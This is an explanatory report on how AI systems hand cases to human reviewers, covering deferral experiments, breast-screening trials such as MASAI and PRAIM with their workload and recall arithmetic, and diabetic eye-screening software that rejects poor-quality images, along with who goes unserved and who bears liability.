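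This overlap between human and machine mistakes limits what deferral can achieve. Without seeing the AI's prediction, participants were right on 66.3% of the pictures that the AI got right and on 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is about chance. The sample contained equal numbers of both kinds, but the AI was right on 57.7% of all the pictures it declined. Adjusted for that, the participants' accuracy would be about 59.6%, so handing them these pictures would gain only about 2 points over using the AI's predictions. A designer who relied on past volunteers' accuracy of about 96% on pictures in general would have expected a much larger gain. However, the participants had only brief training, and people who know the Serengeti well might do better.

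The deferral note helped in the camera-trap study, while deferral in the clinician experiment came with more missed treatments. The amount of information withheld may explain the difference. Each camera-trap picture involves one yes-or-no question, which a deferral note leaves fully open. The clinicians saw scores for some diseases and a blank for another, which could prompt them to compare the two. Bondi and colleagues think the note made people concentrate harder because it signalled a difficult picture. Clinicians also rated cases as harder when the tool deferred, but this doesn't seem to have helped them.

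Bondi and colleagues don't expect their exact pattern to carry over to other datasets or to experts. Two specialists who took the same survey both did better with the deferral note, though the other effects differed somewhat between them. Designers need to test the message separately. Showing more information isn't always safer, since a reviewer who sees the AI's uncertain guess can endorse the error that the abstention was meant to catch.

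A system can also decide what to show a person after they have given a first opinion. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes an experiment by Noti and Chen in which people predicted whether defendants would cause problems if released before trial. The policy revealed an algorithm's risk score only when the score was predicted to be more accurate than the person's initial estimate. People made better predictions under this policy than when they always saw the score. This kind of abstention reduces automation bias but doesn't save labour, because the person still has to make an initial estimate in every case.

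### Which cases people receive

People see declined cases one after another, and earlier cases can affect how they judge later ones. Pesenti and colleagues studied what happens when most of the cases belong to one class. In the first half of their work, they examined whether deferral algorithms produce such lopsided mixes. The second half was their galaxy experiment.

The researchers tested three methods on chest X-rays. One declines images on which the model has low confidence, one compares that confidence with a prediction of the human's error, and one trains the model and the deferral rule together. Pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, was the rare class, at 3.21% of the training images. When the methods declined about 10% of all images, they declined between 38% and 48% of those showing a pneumothorax.

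Despite this strong skew, most of the X-rays in the reviewer's queue don't show a collapsed lung. If the condition is as rare in use as in training, about 32 of every 1,000 X-rays show it, and the methods decline 12 to 15 of those. The reviewer sees about 100 X-rays in total, so 12% to 15% of them show the condition. This makes the queue more balanced than the original stream, where about 3% do.

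In other tests, the researchers deliberately made one class scarce in the training data, and that class then dominated the declined cases. With galaxy images, it made up about 90% of the declined set under two of the methods and 67% under the third. With a collection of offensive tweets, its share rose from about half to roughly 90% under all three methods. So the problem probably matters most when a class that is common in use was badly under-represented in training, which is one form of distribution shift.

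The 226 participants in the second half each sorted 150 galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth", without being told whether their answers were right. Average accuracy was 75% when the two types were evenly mixed, and 65% or 66% when nine in ten images were of one type. Accuracy on smooth galaxies was 72% with the even mix, 62% when nine in ten images were smooth, and 79% when only one in ten was. Overall accuracy fell with the uneven mixes because people got worse at identifying the more common type, which made up most of their images.

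The losses were on the common type of case, whereas psychologists might have predicted losses on the rare type. In airport security and breast screening, people tend to miss things that rarely appear, which is known as the prevalence effect. Pesenti and colleagues suspect a "test-taker's effect", named after students who have answered B several times in a row and start to doubt that the next answer can be B too. In both lopsided groups, when participants changed their answer after a run of identical ones, they were more likely to be wrong the longer the run had been. People with an even mix didn't show this pattern.

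The researchers looked for that pattern only after seeing the main result, so the explanation is plausible but needs a new test. If it's right, telling reviewers the likely mix of cases or giving them regular feedback could help. A radiologist who knows that most scans are normal probably wouldn't expect an even split. For such professionals, the prevalence effect, which leads to missed disease, may remain the bigger danger.

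Well-chosen cases can also improve people's work. In an experiment with 196 participants, Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (*Human-AI Collaboration*, 2023) found that people performed better and were more satisfied when an AI model delegated cases to them than when they did the task alone. Knowing that the AI had chosen the cases made no difference. The improvement came with greater self-efficacy, which is people's belief that they can do the task well.

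These results are consistent with the disappointing accuracy on camera-trap pictures. Bondi and colleagues' system declined pictures when the model's confidence fell in a middle range, and people found those pictures difficult too. Delegating cases that are hard for the model but easy for a person would improve accuracy and probably morale. Satisfaction is a weaker guide, since reviewers may enjoy a manageable set of cases and still make mistakes that nobody reports back to them.

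Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, studied a classification task on which the AI was more accurate than people. People and the AI together outperformed the AI alone when the AI chose which cases to hand to people, but not when people chose which cases to give to the AI. This supports letting the AI choose, although it doesn't show that people will perform equally well under every threshold and workload.

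### Accuracy that falls with workload

A deferral algorithm normally treats a reviewer's hundredth case of the day like the first. The system in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, called FALCON, instead keeps a count n of the cases it has handed to the person in a session. The person's accuracy w(n) follows a curve with two parts:

w(n) = w₀ + (w_peak − w₀)(n/a)², while n is at most a

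w(n) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + exp(k(n − b))), once n exceeds a

Accuracy starts at w₀, rises to w_peak by case a as the person warms up, and then falls towards w_base. The decline is steepest around case b, and k sets how sharp it is. With one of the paper's example settings and a session of 200 cases, accuracy starts at 90% and peaks at 100% after 10 cases. It is about 98% after 50 cases, 85% after 75 and 72% after 100.

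Each deferral also lowers the person's accuracy on later cases. Suppose the person has decided 50 cases and will receive 50 more regardless. If the system adds one extra case now, each later case moves one place further down the curve. Together, these shifts add w(50) − w(100) expected errors, or about a quarter of an error. The system should therefore hand over the extra case only if the person is at least 25 percentage points more likely than the AI to get it right. In Mozannar and Sontag's formula, this loss would be part of c(x), the penalty for asking the human, but here it depends on the rest of the day's work.

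FALCON learns such trade-offs by trial and error on simulated sessions. It gets a reward for each correct final answer, whether from the AI or a person, and a penalty if the share of cases it hands over falls outside a set range. The researchers compared it with four other deferral methods on everyday photographs, images labelled by emotion, and images of colon tissue and mouse bone. Its accuracy on the everyday photographs, averaged over all levels of coverage, was 74.0%, compared with 71.0% for the best alternative. Its lead on the other three datasets was between 0.9 and 1.5 percentage points.

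FALCON's advantage grew as the fatigue became more severe. On the everyday photographs, it led the best alternative by only 0.8 points when the simulated person stayed above 80% accuracy and all methods had trained on that pattern. The lead was 5 points when the person's accuracy fell from over 90% to under 50% within 80 cases. That is an extreme decline for a professional. A 1997 study of mammogram reading found that radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. FALCON still led when the researchers applied that curve to the colon images.

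No person made a decision in any of these tests, even the one based on radiologists. The simulated human is equally accurate on easy and hard images, unlike the people in Bondi and colleagues' experiment, who struggled on the same pictures as the AI. This probably makes deferring hard cases look better than it is. In the workload count, every case also adds the same amount of fatigue. But if the AI keeps the easy cases, a reviewer's 50 cases are all difficult and may be as tiring as a much longer ordinary list.

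Fatigue curves also vary between tasks. Pesenti and colleagues' participants showed no decline across 150 galaxies, though theirs was a short online job with a bonus for the best scores. A hospital would need to measure fatigue in its own reviewers, and it could also give them breaks. FALCON's simulated reviewers recover only between sessions, so the simulation can't show whether a better deferral rule would help more than a ten-minute rest.

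## Breast screening in Sweden, Germany and Norway: how much work is saved

Breast screening offers better evidence than simulated reviewers because health services have tried AI routing on hundreds of thousands of women. Most European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists independently examine each mammogram (a breast X-ray). If either sees something suspicious, a consensus meeting decides whether to recall the woman for further tests, such as ultrasound. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) reports that in Norway in 2024, 7.2% of examinations went to consensus, 3.2% led to a recall and 0.63% led to a cancer diagnosis. Most of the time radiologists spend on double reading therefore goes to mammograms of healthy women.

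Double reading still misses some cancers. Those found between screening rounds, called interval cancers, tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) quotes estimates that radiologists could have spotted 20–30% of interval cancers on the previous mammogram.

### One reader or two: the MASAI trial

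MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is the first completed randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a commercial program scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*).

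A radiologist decided every case, so the program's coverage was, strictly speaking, zero. The program determined only whether a second radiologist would also read the examination. This cut the number of readings by 44%, from 109,692 to 61,248, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*. Consensus meetings were about equally common in both groups, at just under 4% of examinations.

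*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared interval cancers over the following two years to find out whether removing a reader caused more cancers to be missed. There were 82 among 53,043 women in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000) and 93 among 52,872 in the control group (1.76 per 1,000).

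MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the standard by more than a margin chosen in advance, here 20%. The interval-cancer rate with AI-supported screening was 0.88 times the rate with standard screening (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end is just below 1.20, so the AI-supported method passed. But the confidence interval includes 1, so the trial didn't show that the method reduces interval cancers. In a group this size, the data are compatible with anything from about 33 fewer interval cancers to about 17 more.

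The Lancet's press release, which ecancer republished, nevertheless described a 12% reduction. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, correctly calls that difference nonsignificant. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), large (38 against 48) or of a more aggressive subtype (43 against 59), but Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

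Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, rose significantly from 73.8% (262 of 355) to 80.5% (338 of 420). Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because women were assigned at random, both groups should have had about the same number with cancer. Apart from chance, the other 65 were either cancers that would have surfaced later, for instance at the next screening round, or slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm. Finding the first kind early is the purpose of screening, and finding the second is overdiagnosis. Both raise sensitivity. Even with the control group's 93 interval cancers, the AI group's sensitivity would have been 78%. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation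 or erosion?* that none of MASAI's three main analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI avoids the main weakness of simulated deferral because radiologists made real decisions with the routing in place, so the results include any change in their behaviour. However, the trial can't separate the effect of the routing from that of the marks on the images, because the AI group had both. The extra detections may come mostly from the marks. If so, a programme that adopted only the routing would save the labour without finding most of the extra cancers.

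### Normal tags and a safety net: the PRAIM study

The German PRAIM study tested a policy closer to abstention. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers about 462,000 women screened at 12 sites. The software, Vara MG, tagged 57% of examinations as "normal", classed 1.5% as highly suspicious and left the remaining 42% unclassified.

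The highly suspicious examinations triggered a "safety net". A radiologist first read the images without help. If she judged them unsuspicious, an alert showed her the area the software had flagged, and she could change her assessment or reject the alert. This order limits automation bias because the radiologist forms an opinion before seeing the alert. In the AI group of 260,739 women, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every 11 alerts.

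After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, a relative increase of 17.6%. Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it. But ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts, accounted for 0.6 per 1,000 of the increase and may never become dangerous. Overdiagnosis is therefore a concern here too, and Eisemann and colleagues did not yet have interval-cancer data to help assess whether the extra detections were beneficial.

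PRAIM's design is much weaker than MASAI's because radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination, and they could already see the normal tag in their worklist when they chose. Some read the tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software, which had better tools for suspicious images. The control group therefore received more of the difficult cases.

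Eisemann and colleagues had to replace their original analysis plan with one that gave more weight to examinations that had a similar chance of being read with or without AI. Before this adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without it, a difference of about 8%, so more than half of the reported gain depends on the statistical model. The direction of the correction makes sense, and a placebo test found almost no leftover effect. But in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) note that radiologists who opt in to using AI may differ from those who don't, and rate the certainty of such non-randomised evidence as very low and that of the evidence from MASAI as moderate.

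In PRAIM, two radiologists still read every examination, so the number of readings did not fall. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations the software tagged as normal, compared with 30 seconds where it gave no opinion. The faster reading is useful only if they still catch the cancers the software missed. They found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations in the AI group (1.3 per 10,000) and 25 among 107,164 in the control group (2.3 per 10,000). The counts are small and the groups weren't comparable, but one would expect this pattern if radiologists look less carefully at images already labelled normal.

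### Images that nobody reads

At least one radiologist read every image in MASAI, and two did in PRAIM and the Norwegian programme. A trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested a rule under which people leave most images unread. CenterWatch's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)* says the plan was for people to read only the examinations that a program called Transpara scores above 7. MASAI also used Transpara, according to Hall's *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact in Reducing* (2026), but one radiologist still read examinations that scored 7.

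The Spanish trial covered 31,301 women. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, while recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes the trial as paired, with both reading strategies applied to the same women. Radiologists therefore still double-read the images that the AI strategy would have left unread. Women would lose that protection if a screening programme adopted the strategy.

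Two other calculations suggest that few detectable cancers would be missed. In the older *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, if radiologists had not read the examinations with scores of 1 to 5, they would have had 54% fewer examinations to read and would have missed 15 of the 949 cancers they found at screening. In PRAIM, if radiologists had not read the tagged examinations, the gain in detection would have fallen from 17.6% to 16.7%.

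But a cancer missed in an unread image is found only when the woman develops symptoms or attends her next screening. Radiologists also notice when an image is too poor to interpret. The Spanish researchers quoted in Murphy's *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* therefore want automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the software before any programme stops having radiologists read the images.

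### The threshold as a staffing choice

The size of these savings follows almost entirely from the routing rule. If a programme has one person read a share s of its examinations, nobody read a share u and two people read the rest, the number of readings falls by

s/2 + u

In MASAI, about 90% of examinations had one reader, so the formula gives a saving of 45%, close to the 44% observed. It also gives the Spanish figure, where u was 63.6%. If AI replaces one reader on every examination, the formula gives a saving of 50%. The AI's accuracy affects how many cancers are found and missed, but not how much labour is saved, so a program that assigned scores at random would save as much if the shares were the same.

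Ciurescu and colleagues make the same point in their review of 26 studies. They decline to average the reported savings because the operator determines the saving by choosing the threshold, which makes it "a configuration parameter, not a property of the technology". Their literature search ended in December 2025, just before MASAI's interval-cancer results appeared. Their statement that such results are still awaited is therefore out of date, but this doesn't affect their argument about thresholds.

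*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of using one AI system on the same 10,889 women at a hospital in Aberdeen, Scotland, partly live and partly by simulation. One simulated workflow cut the number of readings by 44% and missed one cancer that routine reading had found. In a live workflow, the AI reviewed examinations after normal double reading and sent 1,345 back for another look. Radiologists recalled 55 of those women and found 11 more cancers, but the workload rose by 6%.

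In the main workflow, which combined the two approaches, AI replaced the second reader when it agreed with the first that no recall was needed, and it flagged suspicious cases for extra review. This saved 31% of readings if one person settled the disputed cases, 25% if two did and 19% if three did.

| Study | People who read a low-risk image | Change in readings |
|---|---|---|
| PRAIM | Two | None |
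| Aberdeen, main workflow (partly simulated) | One | −19% to −31% |
| MASAI | One | −44% |
| Norwegian calculation | One | −50% |
| Spanish trial, AI strategy | None | −64% |

Staff must also cover the examinations that the AI doesn't handle. In Aberdeen, the system excluded 10.4% of the examinations it received because they fell outside its intended use. A computer fault also kept it from receiving the images of 4,992 women, 29% of the total. A screening service that had already reassigned its second readers would have to find them again during such a fault.

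The savings also depend on the threshold continuing to work. Ciurescu and colleagues describe a British programme where the vendor's preset threshold would have recalled 48.3% of women. Local calibration reduced this to 13.0%, but the rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the X-ray equipment. The upgrade had changed the images though not the women being screened, which is a form of distribution shift. Under a rule like MASAI's, if such an upgrade raised the share of examinations read twice from 10% to 30%, radiologists would have 200 more readings for every 1,000 women and the saving would fall from 45% to 35%. The Aberdeen researchers paused changes to their X-ray equipment for this reason, so their results don't show how the workflows would perform after such a change.

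### Recalls can use up the time saved

Cutting readings by half saves little if reading is a small part of the job. Hovda and colleagues calculated the effect for Norway's 16 breast centres in 2024, on the assumption that AI replaces one of the two readers on every examination. They allowed one minute per reading, a seven-hour day and 180 working days a year:

- 247,122 examinations × 2 minutes = 494,244 minutes, or about 8,237 hours
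- 8,237 hours ÷ 7 = 1,177 working days, or 6.5 years of full-time work
- 70.7 radiologist positions × 180 days = 12,726 working days available
- 1,177 ÷ 12,726 = about 9% of radiologists' time

Removing one reader would save half of this time, about 4.5% of radiologists' total or 3.3 years of full-time work nationwide. MASAI's 44% cut in screen reading would save about 4%. Radiologists spend the rest of their time on other tasks, such as attending consensus meetings and seeing recalled women and patients with symptoms.

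Each recall takes a radiologist about an hour. If the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the number of recalls would grow from 7,840 to 13,591. The extra 5,751 hours would come to about 4.6 years of full-time work, more than the 3.3 years saved on reading.

Removing one reading saves a minute per woman, so one extra recall for every 60 women would cancel the saving. That would raise the recall rate by 1.7 percentage points, to about 4.9%. The margin may be narrower still, because Hovda and colleagues rounded the reading time up from a measured average of 41 seconds. At that speed, one extra recall for every 88 women would cancel the saving.

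The rise to 5.5% is a scenario, not a forecast. In MASAI's interim analysis, which Sánchez summarises, the recall rate was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without it. The table applies the Norwegian times to the MASAI and Spanish results to calculate radiologists' hours per 1,000 women, excluding consensus meetings.

| | Reading time saved | Extra recall time | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces one reader, recalls unchanged | 16.7 | 0 | 16.7 |
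| AI replaces one reader, recalls rise from 3.2% to 5.5% | 16.7 | 23 | −6.3 |
| MASAI | 14.7 | 2 | 12.7 |
| Spanish trial, AI strategy | 21.2 | 7 | 14.2 |

The Spanish rule saves 6.5 more hours of reading than MASAI's, but its extra recalls take up 5 of those hours. The 7 extra recalls per 1,000 women came with one more cancer found, but the other six or so women had a worrying appointment and turned out not to have cancer.

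The two savings from triage are probably overestimates, because low-risk images are the quickest to read. In PRAIM, the mean reading time was 39 seconds for tagged examinations and 67 seconds for the others. If a programme dropped one of the two readings for tagged examinations, it would do about 30% fewer readings but save only about 23% of its reading time.

Hovda and colleagues also leave out licence fees, computer integration and the staff time needed to test the system locally and monitor it. However, some of the 70.7 positions were vacant, so reading may take up more than 9% of the time actually worked. They conclude that AI's main benefit may be finding more cancers, with limited savings in radiologists' time.

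### Who gains and who is unmeasured

Hospitals vary widely around the national average. In Hovda and colleagues' figures, reading took 21% of radiologists' time at a centre with two positions and 5% at one with ten. Removing a reader would therefore free about a tenth of radiologists' time at the smaller centre, which may make it much easier to keep a screening service open. The remaining reader might also carry more of the legal blame for a missed cancer.

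The gains look fairly broad among the women screened. In MASAI, the rise in sensitivity was consistent across age groups and levels of breast density, including dense tissue, which can hide a tumour. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers in situ. In PRAIM, estimated detection rose by 12% to 23% in every subgroup by age, density and screening round, although several estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect.

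MASAI did not record race or ethnicity, so nobody can check whether its benefits reached every ethnic group. An average improvement can hide failures in particular groups, as it did with the selective classifiers. If the software gave low scores to one group's cancers, those women would lose the protection of a second reader. None of the 26 studies that Ciurescu and colleagues reviewed had planned to report results by ethnicity. The only one that reported them found the same disparities with AI as with two human readers.

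The Swedish radiologists were also moderately to highly experienced. A less experienced radiologist may be more likely to miss a cancer on a scan that the software has scored as low risk, and under MASAI's rule no second reader would check that scan. Larger trials under way in Norway (150,000 women) and the United States (400,000) could test whether the Swedish results hold elsewhere, but only if they record the characteristics of the women and the readers.

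## Diabetic eye screening: images the software refuses to grade

Breast-screening programmes already employ radiologists who can read the images the software leaves to them. Health services often bring AI into diabetic eye screening because they have too few specialists, so there may be nobody nearby to read an image the software declines, and the patient may have to travel instead.

Screening software looks for signs of diabetic retinopathy, such as blocked or leaking blood vessels, in a photograph of the retina. It also checks whether the photograph is good enough to grade. Refusing to grade a blurred or dark photograph is a sensible precaution, because poor image quality can hide damage. But the quality check doesn't estimate whether a specialist could read the same image, or whether the patient can get to a specialist.

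### Eleven clinics in Thailand

Thailand had around 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review, 2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, a process that could take up to 10 weeks. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that nurses emailed normal-looking pictures in batches covering several weeks, and specialists typically replied within one or two weeks. For worrying pictures, some nurses used instant messaging and usually got an answer within days.

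Google's software could return a result in under 10 minutes and was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory. Over eight months, Beede's team observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that were using it. The software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set a minimum image quality to protect its accuracy, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Each image also had to be uploaded, and one clinic with a slow connection screened only 10 patients in the first two hours.

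In an earlier laboratory study, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) set aside 4,595 of 29,943 Thai images (15%) as ungradable before calculating accuracy. A laboratory study can exclude these images without affecting anyone's care, but in a clinic the patients still need an answer.

The study protocol automatically referred patients whose images the software rejected to an ophthalmologist, so they had to visit another clinic on another day. Some had no car or found it hard to take time off work. Nurses sometimes spent time retaking or editing rejected images, and were frustrated when the software rejected an image of an eye they believed was healthy. The software probably made screening worse for these patients. Under the old routine, a remote specialist would at least have looked at the photograph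 before anyone asked them to travel.

The researchers then changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images alongside the patients' medical records and referred only the patients who needed it (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). The quality threshold did not change, but rejected images now went first to a specialist instead of the patient. Beede also reports that nurses could identify a positive result immediately, which led to quicker referrals.

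### The prospective trial

Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested the system on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. For sight-threatening disease, the software's sensitivity was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked its work. Specificity was about 95% for both. The accuracy figures leave out ungradable images, and the trial excluded people whose eyes the staff could not photograph at all.

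Of the patients, 31.5% were referred for retinopathy, swelling at the centre of the retina (macular oedema), poor eyesight or an ungradable image. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026) reports that the software rejected 8% to 39% of images in this trial, presumably depending on the site. A clinic at the top of that range would have nearly five times as many refusals to handle as one at the bottom, with the same software.

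Specialists still read every image as a safety measure, so the trial didn't reduce their reading. In their commentary *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) call the expected savings in graders' time and improvements in referral attendance "implied but unproven". They add that a correctly referred patient may find no specialist care available.

England's health service has human graders to take on this work. In the model that Retinal Physician describes, software reads the images first and graders read everything it flags, so a false alarm takes up a grader's time but doesn't require the patient to travel. Among eight systems tested on the same London screening records, the best would remove 77% of screenings from the graders' queue nationally and the worst 26%.

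### Software that refuses too much or too little

Refusal rates vary across more recent deployments. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025) sampled 4,537 patients from 45 sites that used Google's system and found that the software rejected more images than human graders did. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of studies from clinical practice, reports ungradable rates of 3% to 24% in several deployments and an even wider gap between software and ophthalmologist in another.

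By contrast, two studies found that the software refused few or no images. In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (2026), it accepted every image from general practice, including 68 that human checkers considered ungradable. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025), at a community health centre in Moga, India, it accepted all but 4 of 686 eyes.

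| Setting | Ungradable according to software | Ungradable according to people |
|---|---|---|
| India, 45 sites | 20.9% | 13.1% |
| One study in the 2025 review | 36% | 16% |
| General practice | 0% | 18.6% |
| Moga, India | 0.6% | 7.3% |

A low refusal rate can mean that the software is grading pictures in which nobody could see the disease. In Moga, 21 of the 50 eyes that people could not grade had cataracts (a clouded lens), and the software refused none of those. It also reported macular oedema in 11 eyes, while the human graders reported it in 34. The study doesn't show that poor images caused those misses, but a clinic that saw only the 99% coverage figure would have no reason to look for them.

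### Who gets no result

The most detailed breakdown comes from *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026), which covers 875 patients at a diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, Germany, in 2020 and 2021. Staff could not get a full set of images for 92 patients, and the software rejected the images of another 228, so 36.6% of patients got no result. That rate is probably near the highest a clinic should expect, because the researchers did not widen patients' pupils with eye drops or let staff retake rejected images.

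The patients who got no result were mostly older people. Those whose images the software rejected had a mean age of 61, and those without a full set of images had a mean age of 64, compared with 46 for patients who got a result. When a cataract obscured the view of an eye, the software rejected about 60% of patients' images, although there were only about 20 such patients for each eye. Only 32% of patients with pupils narrower than 3 mm got a result. These causes overlap because pupils narrow and lenses cloud with age, but Hunfeld and colleagues analysed each factor separately.

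Results also depended on who took the images. One nurse failed to get a full set of images for 15.8% of her patients and another for 3.3%. The software rejected 46.9% of a medical student's image sets on the first day and none on the fourth. After a break of 196 days, the rate was back up to 18.8%, so the rejection rate partly reflects the operator's practice and not just the software.

There is much less evidence on skin or eye pigmentation. The German study did not record ethnicity. *Retinograd-AI* (2025) found that 67.7% of images from Asian and mixed-ethnicity patients were gradable, compared with 80.2% from White patients, but it studied inherited eye diseases with another type of scan. In the English comparison, the systems' detection rates typically varied by less than 2% between groups. This is reassuring about the images the software grades, but it doesn't show whether the software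 refuses images from some groups more often.

The patients without a result may also be sicker. Staff failed to get a full set of images for 37% of the German patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, compared with 10.5% of all patients. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* (2019) cites an older finding, from human graders, that half of patients with ungradable images have significant eye disease.

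### Accuracy with the refused patients counted

Most studies calculate accuracy only for patients who got a result. Hunfeld and colleagues also calculated it for all the patients specialists examined. The software's grade exactly matched a specialist's examination for 54.2% of the patients it graded, but for only 34.2% of the full group.

Leaving refusals out amounts to assuming that somebody else handles them just as well. Let g be the share of patients who get a result, s the software's sensitivity for those patients, and u the share of the others who go on to see a specialist. If specialists miss nothing, and people with the disease are as likely as anyone to get a result, the share of disease that somebody finds is

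g·s + (1 − g)·u

In Karlsburg, the software graded images from 63.4% of patients and detected 94.4% of the severe retinopathy among them. If none of the refused patients saw a specialist, the screening programme would find about 60% of all severe cases. If all of them did, it would find about 96%, but more than a third of all patients would need a specialist appointment. The published figure of 94.4% describes the whole programme only if follow-up also finds 94.4% of the severe cases among refused patients. Severe cases seem harder to photograph, so the detection rate without any follow-up is probably below 60%.

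In a smaller example, from the general-practice study, the software missed 5 of 19 people with retinopathy when every image was included (74% sensitivity). When the images that people had judged to be of poor quality were excluded, it missed 3 of 15 (80% sensitivity). The numbers are too small to conclude much from about that software, but sensitivity changed in the direction one would expect.

### What the maker of LumineticsCore accepts

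In 2018, the Food and Drug Administration cleared its first autonomous diagnostic AI, IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore in the United States. Primary care clinics use it without a doctor reading the images. According to Nicolaus (2019), the software alerts the operator when a picture needs retaking and, if the quality is sufficient, reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy. If so, the clinic should refer the patient; if not, the patient should return in a year.

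The maker, Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the system, which is unusual. Its founder, the ophthalmologist Michael Abramoff, argued in an American Medical Association article that doctors who use the system are in effect outsourcing the decision about the eye exam, so its creator should answer for its performance. *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, by Abramoff, Tobey and Char, goes further and defines autonomous systems as ones that decide without human oversight and whose creator "assumes medical liability". *Introducing Artificial Intelligence Training in Medical Education* (2019) mentions malpractice and liability insurance for such a system, and *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) describes the maker's liability as contractual and "exceptional".

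These accounts all concern decisions the system makes. The liability promise should apply if the system clears a patient who has serious retinopathy and later loses sight. The accounts are vague about other cases. A press release from Digital Diagnostics (2023) describes liability as a way to widen access to new technology, but gives no terms, caps or exclusions.

Such a promise is hard to apply to a refused image, because the software has made no diagnosis that could be wrong. It is also hard to apply when a patient is correctly referred but never reaches a specialist. In both cases, the clinic most likely remains responsible for arranging the next step under ordinary malpractice law. The AMA's position might help a patient. According to *Current status and practical considerations of artificial intelligence use* (2023), the AMA asks developers to take liability for "systemic failure" as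 well as misdiagnosis, and a product that refused a third of its patients could arguably count as one. The maker could reply that a safe product should refuse poor images.

This division gives the maker a reason to set the quality threshold high, since each refusal removes a possible misdiagnosis for which the maker would be responsible and leaves the clinic with another patient to handle. Competition limits how high the maker can set it, because few clinics would keep paying for a system that often gives no answer.

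### Whether refused patients reach a specialist

Retinal Physician cites a randomised trial in young people with diabetes. All those offered AI screening during a clinic visit completed an eye exam, compared with only 22% of those given an ordinary referral. The trial is strong evidence for screening during the visit, but it also suggests a risk when the software rejects an image, because that patient goes back to an ordinary referral.

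Suppose 1,000 patients attend a clinic with Karlsburg's refusal rate, and 22% of those refused go on to see a specialist. The software grades 634 patients and specialists examine 81 more, so 715 get an answer and 285 do not. If the clinic had simply referred everyone, 220 would have got an answer. Even with its refusals, the software gets answers to far more patients than referral alone. But if half of the 285 have significant eye disease, about 140 people leave with it undetected. The real number could be quite different, since the 22% comes from young Americans and the refusal rate from much older German inpatients.

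Patients miss second appointments mostly for practical reasons. Harvard Public Health notes that patients in parts of the United States may wait months for an eye exam, and that time off work and transport are hardest to arrange for people on low incomes. An immediate result can help. MedTech Spectrum's *Study Shows High Patient Satisfaction with AI Eye Screenings* reports that AI screening in Rwanda led more patients to take up referrals. A patient told only that the picture was unusable has less reason to make the trip.

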